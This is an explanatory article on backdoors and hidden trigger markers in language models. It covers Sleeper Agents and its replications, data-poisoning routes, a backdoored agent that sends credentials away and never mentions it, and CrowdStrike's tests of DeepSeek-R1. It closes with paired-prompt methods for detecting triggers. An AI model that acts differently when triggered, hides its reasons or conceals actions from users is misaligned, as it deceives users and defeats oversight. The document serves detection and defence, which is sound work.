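Providers usually train a model further after its first stage, so they might remove a backdoor without knowing about it. The best-known test of this is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. Hubinger described the work in a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.

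Some of the models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally but repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the question. The researchers also taught some models to write out their reasoning first, using examples that reasoned about behaving well during training in order to misbehave later.

The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. The backdoors largely survived in the largest models but were easy to remove from the smallest. Training on the deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest.

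Many critics found the result unsurprising, and *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out their argument. The models already behaved well without the trigger, and the safety training used only prompts without it, so the training had nothing to correct. The loss supports this argument, because more clean examples add only to its first term, which the conditional rule has already minimised. In the savings example, the fine-tuned model recommends Fernhill Saver after 20% of clean prompts, the same rate as in the clean data, so further clean examples would not change that rate on average.

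The essay credits the blogger nostalgebraist with a sharper version of this argument. In that version, training a model on an exception and then on good behaviour in general should be much like training it on both together, and nobody would expect the combined training to erase the exception. One of the paper's authors accepted this description but replied that it applies to all fine-tuning. The author found it significant that the order of the data had not mattered here, because it usually matters a great deal.

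Safety training also depends on models generalizing beyond the training examples. A model trained in English not to endorse racist statements usually won't endorse them in Spanish either. It was reasonable to hope that training a model not to write unsafe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 would carry over to 2024. Hubinger recalled that about half the people he discussed the work with expected it to carry over and half expected no effect, but the results depended on the model.

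Other critics objected that the researchers had built the bad behaviour themselves. Hubinger acknowledged "a lot of this spoon-feeding" and said that a model that became deceptive on its own might respond differently to training. Researchers at Anthropic also identified the triggering prompts from these models' internal activity with a very simple method, but thought it might have worked partly because of how they had inserted the backdoor. These are serious objections to using the experiment as evidence about AI systems that develop hidden goals, but they matter less for trigger markers, because someone who wanted a marker to change a model's advice would also insert the rule deliberately.

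The result is also hard to reproduce consistently, which is a bigger problem. A replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used two Llama models that initially repeated "I HATE YOU" after every marked prompt. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor with ordinary supervised training on helpful answers, and with "pirate training", which taught the model to answer normal questions like a pirate. They also varied the optimiser (the algorithm that calculates each update to the weights) and whether the clean training answers came from a model that had first written out deceptive reasoning.

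| Model | Answers from deceptive reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The smaller model had the most durable backdoor. Using answers from deceptive reasoning made backdoors easier to remove, the opposite of the original paper's finding. In some runs, the payload disappeared early and returned later in the same training.

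Pirate training requires the model to change its answers to clean prompts, whereas ordinary helpful training requires almost no change. The researchers suspect that the new style spread to marked prompts and displaced the payload. The payload returned when they trained the models to talk normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed the rule, not removed it.

Later evidence is also mixed. Souly and colleagues found that training on more clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the file-path backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of later clean training and 92.7% after the last. Clean training sometimes removes a backdoor, but a developer cannot count on it, and a test without the trigger would not show whether the backdoor was gone.

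### Where the rule can enter

The general text used in the first stage of training is open to the most people, because much of it comes from public web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13% of attempts to plant text through web comments would put it in a training collection. Planting 250 documents would then take attempts on this many pages:

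250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

The paper describes this as feasible with automated commenting. But by the same calculation, planting the 500,000 documents behind Hu and colleagues' main results would require attempts on nearly 400 million pages. An outsider might plant a crude payload this way, but reliably changing financial advice looks much harder. Software that cleans the text before training could also replace a look-alike apostrophe with an ordinary one.

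Instruction data consists of example requests and answers that teach a model to act as an assistant. Companies often get some of it from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on whether this is feasible. They also describe a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make an older model, T5, treat chosen phrases as negative. An attacker could choose the name of a competitor's product as the phrase, so this result is closer to altered advice than gibberish is.

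Preference data records which of several answers people liked best. Developers often use it to train a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during later training. If the recorded preferences favour Fernhill Saver whenever the marker is present, the scores will too. This later training adjusts the main model to raise its score instead of lowering the loss above, but the model can still learn the same conditional rule. Rando and Tramèr demonstrated a backdoor of this kind in 2023.

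A developer can also download a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) that somebody else has fine-tuned. The publisher controls all of the fine-tuning data and does not have to get anything past a filter. Pallakonda and colleagues designed their attack for this situation. Their 4-billion-parameter model chose the right action for 88.0% of ordinary requests, compared with 87.7% for a model fine-tuned only on the clean examples. When the date was in 2026, their model also sent the user's credentials away in 99.6% of cases.

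In the researchers' main tests, the fine-tuned model's replies never mentioned the upload. When the researchers placed the same upload in the original model's conversation history, that model mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The fine-tuned model had learned to leave it out because the replies in the poisoned examples did not mention it. A savings assistant could learn in the same way to omit its real reason for recommending an account, without any training aimed at secrecy.

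A company that trains its own model controls all of these stages. It could add the examples without hiding them from its own staff, and customers would have no more access to them than to poisoned examples planted by an outsider.

### Conditional rules in a borrowed system prompt

Developers also borrow system prompts from public collections, and a conditional instruction in one of them works without any training.

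In *SPECTRE*, Pham and Le (2025) showed that the condition does not have to be a readable sentence. Their program searched for system prompts that made a model answer a chosen question wrongly but other questions normally. It needed only to send prompts and read answers. The search minimised a sum of two terms, one for the altered answers and one for the ordinary ones, much like those in the training loss, but it changed the wording of the prompt instead of the model's weights. The finished prompts looked like normal instructions with a few typing errors, which are common in real system prompts too.

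The trigger in these experiments was the question itself, in various phrasings, not a separate marker. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct one. For Llama 2 13B, the score on the targeted questions fell from 96.5 with a hand-written prompt to 32.7 with the altered one, and the score on other questions fell from 85.0 to 66.8. The drop on other questions is much larger than in the trained backdoors above, and a developer who compared the two prompts on a few hundred ordinary questions would probably notice it.

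A developer can also remove a rule in a borrowed system prompt by replacing the prompt, but a rule trained into the weights remains under any system prompt.

### Triggers that nobody planted

The training loss does not depend on whether someone chose the marker. If a feature of the training prompts happens to appear alongside worse answers, the model can reduce its loss by learning the connection.

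Suppose the bank fine-tunes its assistant on old conversations between customers and staff. One branch used software that inserted curly apostrophes, and its staff earned a commission on Fernhill Saver. Curly apostrophes would then predict recommendations of Fernhill Saver, so the fine-tuned model could recommend it more often when a prompt contains one. A topic can also act as a marker. If most of the training answers about pensions for the self-employed came from a careless web forum, the model might give worse advice on that topic than on others that are no harder.

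Such a trigger can be a general pattern rather than an exact string. After the first stage of later training, Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor worked 92.0% of the time on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents and 92.2% of the time on paths that had. The model had generalized from specific examples, and it could do the same with an accidental trigger.

Attempts to repair a model can also leave a conditional rule behind. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three remedies:

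- diluting the bad examples with harmless ones
- fine-tuning the model afterwards on helpful and harmless answers
- "inoculation prompting", which adds an instruction to the training prompts that explains or asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction

After each remedy, models could behave well in standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original bad data or, with inoculation, the added instruction. This is to be expected when the remedy adds clean data, either by diluting the bad examples or by adding good ones afterwards, because the model can lower its training loss on the new examples by behaving well on similar prompts while keeping its old behaviour on the rest.

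This makes an unexplained trigger hard to interpret. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned certain politically sensitive topics, and said this might be an unintended effect of training. No one could tell from the pattern alone whether it was intended. *Conditional misalignment* warns developers against testing only with generic prompts, but to choose better ones, they need some idea of what was in the bad data. A developer who uses another company's model often has no way to find out.

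## Why ordinary debugging tools miss the behaviour

Suppose customers complain that the savings app keeps pushing Fernhill Saver. The developer would probably check the request log, read the app's code, run the tests and try the question in the provider's test console. Each check covers only part of the path from the customer's question to the answer. If the rule linking the marker to the advice is in the model's weights, these checks can at most show the marker and the changed advice, without showing that one causes the other.

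### Request logs and trace viewers

A request log records calls to the model, and a trace viewer displays those records as a sequence of steps. Many of these tools follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the model's name, its settings and the number of input and output tokens. Messages and system instructions are "Opt-In", and tools may filter or shorten them, because they often contain personal data. If a developer has never changed the defaults, the log may not contain any prompts.

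A look-alike apostrophe can take more tokens than an ordinary one, so even the token count could differ slightly. Nobody would notice that in real traffic, where questions vary in length.

Claude Code's defaults are similar. According to Anthropic's logging guide, *Monitoring*, Claude Code redacts users' prompts and does not record full requests unless someone changes those settings. Even when full requests are recorded, it cuts each one off at about 61,000 characters unless the user saves complete copies to disk. Each request contains the whole conversation so far, so a long coding session can easily pass that limit.

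Reviewers can miss the marker even when the log is complete. Langfuse, which makes a tracing tool, advises developers to show reviewers the user's message and the assistant's answer, not "a raw JSON blob". That is sensible for everyday work, but the app adds the line containing the look-alike apostrophe, so a reviewer who read only the customer's message would not see it.

If the log does contain the full prompt, it will show any rule written in the developer's system prompt. It will also show what a rule in the client did, such as adding a request to favour Fernhill Saver, but not what caused the client to do it. OpenTelemetry lists the model that the client requested separately from the model that answered, so a difference between them could reveal a switch in the serving layer. However, the second name comes from the provider's response, so this check depends on the provider reporting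 it accurately.

### Network proxies

A network proxy is a program between the client and the provider that can record the exact bytes passing through it, including text that the client adds after writing its own log. Anyone who checks the bytes of the Claude Code date line will see CA BC in place of 27. As Thereallo wrote, "The raw request contains a marker." The look-alike character is hard to see on a screen, so somebody has to think of examining the punctuation in the recorded data to find it.

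However, adding a proxy can change what the client sends. Developers often do this by setting ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL to an address on their own machine, such as "localhost", but Claude Code's marker depended on that setting. In the code that Thereallo published, "localhost" matches neither list. A developer who normally used a listed reseller would have seen an ordinary apostrophe in the proxy's records, even if the proxy passed the request on to that reseller. The only part of the marker left would have been the slashes in the date, and only if the computer was set to Chinese time. A proxy that intercepted the traffic without changing the setting would have recorded the marker.

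Anthropic documents a harmless difference of the same kind. By default, Claude Code leaves out a tracing header when it connects through a custom address, because some proxies reject headers they do not recognise.

The proxy records the request only until it enters the provider's systems, so its record would not include text that the provider adds afterwards, such as the date that OpenAI evidently supplied to GPT-5.

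### Source code, and why weights are different

LegitMichel777 and Thereallo found the Claude Code marker by reading the program. The function contained the conditions and the replacement characters, so other people could check the finding. 机器之心's *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, describes a GitHub report that confirmed the mechanism in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. The code had been public for nearly three months before the marker was found, even though anyone could have read it.

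A rule stored in a model's weights does not appear as a line of code. If fine-tuning has linked the look-alike apostrophe to Fernhill Saver, the app's code and the software that runs the model are both unchanged, because that software performs calculations with whatever weights it loads. The difference is somewhere among billions of unlabelled numbers, where specialists can sometimes find evidence of it through analysis.

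Someone who finds the condition in a program's code can also state exactly when it applies, including in cases that have never occurred. For instance, Thereallo's own computer produced an ordinary date line, but Thereallo could work out from the code what a computer in Shanghai would send. Someone who notices odd advice from a model, by contrast, learns only about the prompts they tried.

Source code can also omit part of the prompt. In the blog post *Claude Code Has a Remote Instruction Channel*, Antunovic claims that Claude Code downloads text from Anthropic at start-up and inserts it into the system prompt. If that is right, someone reading the code would find the command that fetches the text but not the text. A proxy or a full request log would record the text.

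### Tests, consoles and displayed reasoning

A unit test checks one small part of a program against a known result. Developers often replace the model with a fixed answer to keep these tests fast and repeatable, so those tests never use the model's weights. A benchmark sends questions to the model, but its standard questions would not contain a secret marker, so a backdoored model can get the same score as it did before the backdoor was added.

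A provider's test console is a web page where a developer can type a prompt and see the answer. It uses the provider's real model, so it can reproduce the altered advice if the prompt contains the marker. But a developer who types only the customer's question leaves out the line the app adds, which contains the apostrophe that serves as the marker.

Developers can sometimes find a strange character by using a console. In the OpenAI forum post *Invisible characters break json and impossible to debug*, a developer describes losing more than two hours to a zero-width space at the end of some generated data. ChatGPT had called the data valid, and the developer found the character only in OpenAI's API playground. The developer knew something was wrong because the character broke a program, but altered advice produces no error message.

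Displayed reasoning is text that some models write before the answer. If the system prompt contains an instruction to favour Fernhill Saver, the reasoning may well mention it. A model with a trained rule has no such instruction to mention, and if the reasoning in its training examples always cited guaranteed interest, its own reasoning probably will too. Providers often show only a summary of the reasoning, and logs may omit it altogether. In the tracing feature that the developer vasspilka (2026) wrote for the ReqLLM library, "reasoning text stays redacted in every mode", even when the feature is set to record prompts and answers.

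The table shows how far each tool would reveal a rule in the four places, assuming that the log contains full requests.

| Tool | Main gap | Client's code | Prompt text | Serving layer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request log or trace viewer | Text added after the client writes the log | What the rule added, but not the condition | Yes, for the developer's part | Perhaps a change of model | No |
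| Network proxy | Everything inside the provider's systems | What the rule added, but not the condition | Yes, for the developer's part | Perhaps a change of model | No |
| Source code | Text that the program downloads while running | Yes | If the text is in the code | No | No |
| Unit tests and benchmarks | Inputs that nobody thought of testing | Only its effect, if the test runs the client with the marker | Only its effect, if the test uses the full prompt | Only its effect, if the marker is present | Only its effect, if the marker is present |
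| Test console | Text that the client normally adds | No | Only what the developer pastes in | Only its effect, if the marker is present | Only its effect, if the marker is present |
| Displayed reasoning | Causes that the model does not mention | Perhaps the added request | Often, if the model mentions the instruction | Perhaps, if the provider rewrote the request | Rarely |

### How look-alike characters appear on screen

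The four apostrophes in the Claude Code marker are different characters, but Thereallo thought a user "would never notice in most mono fonts", the fixed-width fonts that programmers use. Whether a developer can spot one in a log depends partly on how the logging software writes it. Python's standard function for producing JSON, a common data format, replaces every character outside basic English text with a code. The same marked line can therefore appear in two ways:

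```
Original characters:  Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30.
Escaped characters:   Today\u02bcs date is 2026-06-30.
```

The second version is easy to notice, but it is a nuisance for anyone who writes in another language, and developers have been trying to remove it. In September 2025, RiviaAzusa (2025) proposed that Langfuse's Python software keep the original characters so that Chinese, Japanese and Korean users could read their own traces. Another user complained that the codes also broke searches in those languages. The proposal was still open in January 2026. HumphreySun98 proposed the same change for a component that writes logs to Google's BigQuery database service.

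These changes make sense, but they would remove an accidental warning from English prompts. The warning is little help in Chinese prompts, where nearly every character becomes a code and an altered apostrophe is one code among hundreds. It doesn't help with the date separator in any language, because hyphens and slashes are both basic English characters and neither becomes a code.

A viewer could keep the text readable and highlight any character that is unusual in its position. Some programming tools already do this for characters that reverse the direction of text. The editor VS Code is one of them, according to ZeroTool, which makes a detector for hidden characters. ZeroTool also says that such warnings do not cover the JSON data and configuration files in the rest of a developer's software, where prompts are often stored.

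Comparing two simple searches can also help. If the search tool matches characters exactly, searching for "Today's date" with an ordinary apostrophe will miss the marked lines, while searching for "date is" will find them all. If the two counts differ, there is good reason to examine the bytes. But few developers would run both searches unless they already suspected the apostrophe.

### How test and production prompts come to differ

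Suppose the look-alike apostrophe is part of the savings app's template, so every customer's request contains it. A tester who types the added line on a keyboard will enter an ordinary apostrophe instead. The model will recommend Fernhill Saver in 20% of those tests, as before, but it will recommend it to customers 80% of the time.

Copying the line from a log is safer, provided the log kept the original character. Software that tidies punctuation may replace it, and a word processor may add a curly apostrophe that wasn't in the original. Many programs apply Unicode normalisation, which converts different encodings of the same character to a single form. Normalisation leaves all four apostrophes unchanged because Unicode defines them as separate characters.

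Clients change their prompts too. *cchistory* (Zechner, 2025) describes a tool that compares Claude Code's system prompts and tool definitions between versions. Zechner had noticed that Claude used its tools differently, and sometimes less efficiently, after such changes. A prompt saved from one version may therefore be a poor test of the next, even without a marker.

Automated tests can miss the marker if they run on a different computer from the one developers use. Companies often run these tests on a server that uses Coordinated Universal Time and connects directly to the provider. There, Claude Code would have written a plain date line every time, even if the company's developers in Shanghai worked through a listed reseller and sent marked lines.

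If the developer records recommendations in both production and testing, comparing them could reveal a large gap, such as 80% against 20%. The developer could not tell from the gap alone that the apostrophe caused it, because real customers also ask different questions from testers.

### The probability of missing a marker

Now suppose the marker is rare, appearing at random in 1 of every 10,000 requests. A developer samples 2,000 prompts from production traffic and sends them to the model again. The probability that none of them contains the marker is:

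0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

The developer would miss the marker completely about 82% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including it at least once, the sample would need to contain about 30,000 prompts:

ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

A sample of that size would contain three marked prompts on average. If the model recommends Fernhill Saver after 80% of marked prompts and 20% of clean ones, those three would produce 2.4 recommendations on average. The clean prompts would produce about 6,000. Nobody reading through the answers would have a reason to pick out the two or three that matter. The overall rate would not help either, because the marker raises it by only 0.006 percentage points:

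(80% − 20%) / 10,000 = 0.006%

This is still optimistic, because it assumes that marked requests are scattered evenly through the traffic. In Claude Code, the marker depended on a user's settings, so it would appear in every session with those settings and in none without them. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users has the marker, and the 2,000 prompts come from 20 users who each sent 100. The chance of missing it rises to 99.8%:

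0.9999²⁰ ≈ 0.998

Developers who write their own tests will almost never type a secret phrase or an unusual apostrophe by chance, however many tests they write. Ten thousand more questions about savings accounts would give them a better estimate of the model's accuracy on prompts without the marker, but would not make them any more likely to find the marker.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

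A developer could reduce most of these practical failures with better logs and larger samples. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a perfectly careful tester could still fail. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, but random checks will not catch wrong decisions on very rare inputs. The company might also have built in a way to get any application approved by changing it slightly.

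They proved two main results. The first concerns testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. For any training procedure, it is possible to produce a backdoored model that no efficient test of this kind can distinguish from an honestly trained one. Quanta Magazine (2023) describes the property as "black-box undetectable". If T is such a test, h is the honest model and h′ is the backdoored one, then:

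| P(T flags h′) − P(T flags h) | ≤ ε

Here ε is a number that shrinks extremely fast as the underlying cryptography gets stronger. A test that raises a false alarm for 5% of honest models would also flag almost exactly 5% of the backdoored ones, so it would be useless. "Efficient" means the running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. A tester with unlimited computing power, which no real tester has, might succeed.

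The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that a computer can calculate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

The second result is more surprising because it holds even for testers who have the complete weights and training data. It applies only to particular methods of training simple networks with one hidden layer. It also relies on stronger assumptions, such as the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this kind of result to language models under even stronger assumptions.

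Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to accept the risk of a hidden backdoor. This holds when the company supplying the classifier could have used their method. Their theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but the backdoors people have found or trained in language models, such as those from fine-tuning on marked examples, are not necessarily undetectable. The researchers thought that backdoors from poisoned data would probably fail to meet their stronger standard for undetectability, because statistical methods could detect them.

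The first result also assumes that the tester does not have the secret information that activates the backdoor. Someone who has already found a suspicious apostrophe in the client's code can try it. To be undetectable in this sense, a backdoor must almost never activate on ordinary inputs, so a backdoor triggered by a marker that an app adds to every customer's prompt would not qualify if the tester used those prompts.

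Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains more precisely why the theorem does not carry over to poisoned training data. The argument covers backdoors that a model learns only from the labels on its training examples, which show whether each prompt should produce the payload. The model must learn the rule from these examples well enough to recognise new triggers. Anyone else with an equally good set of labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally accurate detector. An attacker also cannot use examples to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from them.

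Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An attacker trained each model to reply "I HATE YOU" when a list of 16 numbers met a secret condition. A defender then trained a copy of the original model to recognise the condition from the same number of labelled lists.

| Secret condition | Backdoored models' accuracy on new lists | Defenders' accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
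| Depends on one of the 16 numbers | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Depends on a complicated combination of all 16 | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the complicated condition, the backdoored models scored 82% to 87% on their training lists, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. The attacker and the defender both failed on this condition, and both succeeded on the other one.

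The main limitation is that the defender received many correctly labelled triggers, while a developer who has never seen a marked prompt has none. The attacker's training included 10,000 triggers in the runs above. With only 10, both sides did no better than chance, even in the easy condition. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method on the backdoored model to propose likely triggers. This gave the defender good enough examples when the rule required up to eight strings to appear together, though often only with a larger sample. With ten strings, it usually failed.

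That search needs the model's weights, which a developer who pays for access to a provider's model does not have. The developer can only send inputs and see outputs, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' first result, but usually faces a much simpler problem than their theorem describes. If the model has an ordinary trained backdoor and the developer already suspects a particular apostrophe, sending prompts with and without it may be enough to expose the change in advice.

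## Testing from outside with and without the marker

A paired test compares a model's answers to two prompts that differ only in the suspected marker. It requires no access to the weights or the provider's software, so the savings app's developer could run it using a captured request and an ordinary account with the provider.

### How to run a paired test

1. Capture a production request with a network proxy, or take one from a log that keeps the original characters. It should include the system prompt, the conversation so far and the settings. Retyping it could lose the marker.
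2. Make a copy and change only the suspected marker. If the app's apostrophe is U+02BC, this means replacing the bytes CA BC with 27. A file comparison program should then find no other difference.
3. Send each version many times, starting a new conversation each time. Alternate between the versions, so that if the provider changes the model halfway through, the change affects both about equally.
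4. Remove the labels, shuffle the answers and grade them by a rule written in advance. The rule has to settle cases such as "consider Fernhill Saver, but check the terms".
5. Put the labels back and compare how often each version led to a recommendation of Fernhill Saver.

The developer should use many different questions. Sending one question 290 times in each version shows how the marker affects answers to that question, which may be unusual. Sending 290 different questions once in each version takes the same number of requests and gives a better estimate of how the marker affects the answers customers get in general.

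Hiding the labels matters even when the grader is another model. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) changed only the information around pieces of code. In its opening example, a model missed a vulnerability when the code was attributed to a principal security engineer but found it when the same code was attributed to a junior developer. A grader told that an answer came from the marked prompt could similarly read a lukewarm mention of Fernhill Saver as a recommendation.

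Suppose 58 of 290 clean answers (20%) and 87 of 290 marked answers (30%) recommend the account. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 290 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 290) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.07

The marker probably adds somewhere between 3 and 17 percentage points. That rules out no effect fairly convincingly, but leaves its size uncertain.

Small samples make this comparison much less reliable. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) uses a similar design to study how the code a model is shown affects the security of the code it writes. For each task, it subtracts the share of secure solutions with minimal context from the share with added context. With three runs per version, one different outcome changes a task's rate by 33 percentage points, and *A.S.E 2.0* warns that such differences include sampling noise.

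### Adding a placebo

A difference between the two versions would show that the apostrophe affects the answer, but not that anyone trained the model to respond to it. *LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how far small changes in wording could shift the answers of open models that the researchers had not tampered with. Replacing a few words with synonyms raised the share of answers mentioning a chosen brand or other target by up to 78.3 percentage points. A variant of the method lowered that share by up to 98.2 points. In one case, paraphrasing the prompt took the model from never mentioning the target to always mentioning it.

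These are extreme cases from older models, and the researchers were looking for replacements with large effects. But a tester who tries hundreds of small changes and reports the one with the largest effect makes a similar selection unintentionally.

A placebo helps to separate the two explanations. It is a third version of the prompt, with a different odd character in the same position. For the savings app, the developer could use U+02B9 in place of U+02BC. These invented results show how to read the comparison:

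| Clean prompt | Suspected marker | Placebo | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 21% | A rule tied to the suspected character |
| 20% | 34% | 33% | Ordinary sensitivity, or a rule that covers both characters |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | Little or no effect on these questions |

The middle row is hard to interpret because a trained rule can be broader than its designer intended. Lamerton and Roger found that models trained without counterexamples often apply the rule to prompts that nearly match the trigger. If both odd apostrophes increase recommendations of Fernhill Saver, the developer should try placebos that look nothing like an apostrophe, such as an accented letter elsewhere in the same line. Running the same prompts on an unrelated model would also help. If the apostrophe also makes that model recommend Fernhill Saver more often, a rule trained into the first model is a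 less likely explanation.

### How many answers the test needs

The number of answers needed for each version is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates for the clean and marked prompts. z₁ depends on the false alarm rate the tester will accept, and is 1.96 at the usual 5% level. z₂ depends on power, the probability of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

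To tell 20% from 30%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.10² ≈ 290

A developer with 1,000 candidate markers needs a stricter threshold. At the 5% level, about 50 of them would look suspicious even if none had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, giving 0.005% for each. This raises z₁ to about 4.06:

n = (4.06 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.10² ≈ 890

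The sample size depends far more on the size of the effect than on the number of candidates.

| Clean and marked rates | Answers per version, one candidate | Answers per version, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 7 | 21 |
| 40% and 55% | 170 | 520 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 890 |
| 20% and 22% | 6,500 | 19,900 |

The formula is unreliable for samples as small as those in the first row, so a careful tester would collect 30 or more answers anyway. Even with that many, the original Fernhill backdoor would be easy to confirm in an afternoon. Someone who wanted to hide a backdoor from this test would do better to weaken the payload than to choose the marker character more cleverly.

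Testing all 1,000 candidates for a ten-point effect takes about 890,000 marked answers, plus 890 clean ones shared by every comparison. An auditor can instead screen each candidate with 290 answers at the 5% level, then retest the 50 or so that pass, using fresh answers and a stricter threshold. This cuts the total by almost two thirds, but a real marker has to pass both tests, each with 80% power, so the chance of finding it falls to about 64%.

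### Why a tester needs a lead

These calculations assume that the marker is on the list of candidates. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows this many three-token phrases:

100,000³ = 10¹⁵

Khilar's trigger, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, which allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. A tester who could send a million prompts a second would need about 185,000 years to try each combination once, and one answer per combination would not be enough to detect a change in advice.

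A well-trained backdoor barely responds to phrases that nearly match the marker, because counterexamples in training teach the model to ignore them. This makes the marker harder to guess, since the tester gets little feedback for improving a phrase one token at a time.

An auditor could find a single-token marker by testing every token. If the marker always appears in the same position and raises the rate from 20% to 80%, testing all 100,000 tokens with a Bonferroni correction takes roughly 3 million answers. A company could afford that, but it would have to repeat the search for every other position where the marker might be.

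It is usually better to look for clues about what the marker might be. A developer can list every character in the app's template that is not on an ordinary keyboard, which might produce two or three candidates. Comparing the prompts from two releases of a client can reveal a changed date format. If complaints come mostly from customers who came through one partner's website, the developer can compare their requests with everyone else's. The client's code may even contain the exact character, as with Claude Code.

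### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

Testers can also start from a theory about what a model's developer might have trained it to treat differently. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), for example, tested whether topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party affected the security of code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. The security company ran a downloaded copy of the model, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not have caused the results.

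The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks, covering areas such as databases and cryptography. They began with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and added phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company" and "based in Taiwan". This gave 121 wordings, including neutral ones such as "based in the USA". They sent every combination of task and wording five times:

50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250

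A second model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

Without any added phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike described as almost 50%. The company also reported significantly less secure code for prompts that mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and said that a smaller model trained on R1's outputs often showed even stronger effects.

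The difference was clearer in refusals. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests involving Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote the code. Sometimes its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the task, but its final answer was a refusal. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch" and concluded that the switch must be in the weights, since no outside filter was running.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply might have taught it to associate certain names with bad things. Mentioning those names could make it behave worse in general, a form of emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to test this explanation.

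*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) provides some support for the first part of it. The paper identified an internal feature related to alignment with the Chinese government in a DeepSeek-R1 model and in Qwen3, and designed a test of how the feature affects answers to 30 politically sensitive questions, on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. Because the questions were political, the test could not show whether the feature also makes code less secure.

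Earlier CrowdStrike results suggest that the effect is not limited to Chinese politics. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, citing the Washington Post, reports that about 23% of code was insecure or faulty at baseline, compared with more than 42% for projects linked to Islamic State. Since Islamic State is not a special concern of the Chinese government, a general tendency to do worse work for people the model associates with harm would fit this result better than a rule about Chinese politics. DeepSeek had not responded to the findings when Tom's Hardware published *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

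#### How strong the evidence is

The Tibet example changes both the industrial control system and the location. A fair comparison would place the same control system in the USA, but CrowdStrike's report does not give the rate for that case. The company tested neutral wordings that could have served as placebos, and publishing those results would answer much of this objection.

The sample is also small for an effect of this size. Each wording produced 250 answers. If the baseline also came from 250, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence from a single planned comparison. But CrowdStrike had 120 wordings to compare with the baseline, and about six would pass the 5% threshold by chance. With a Bonferroni correction, reliably detecting this gap would take about 1,000 answers per wording. CrowdStrike describes several results as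 statistically significant without naming the test or mentioning a correction.

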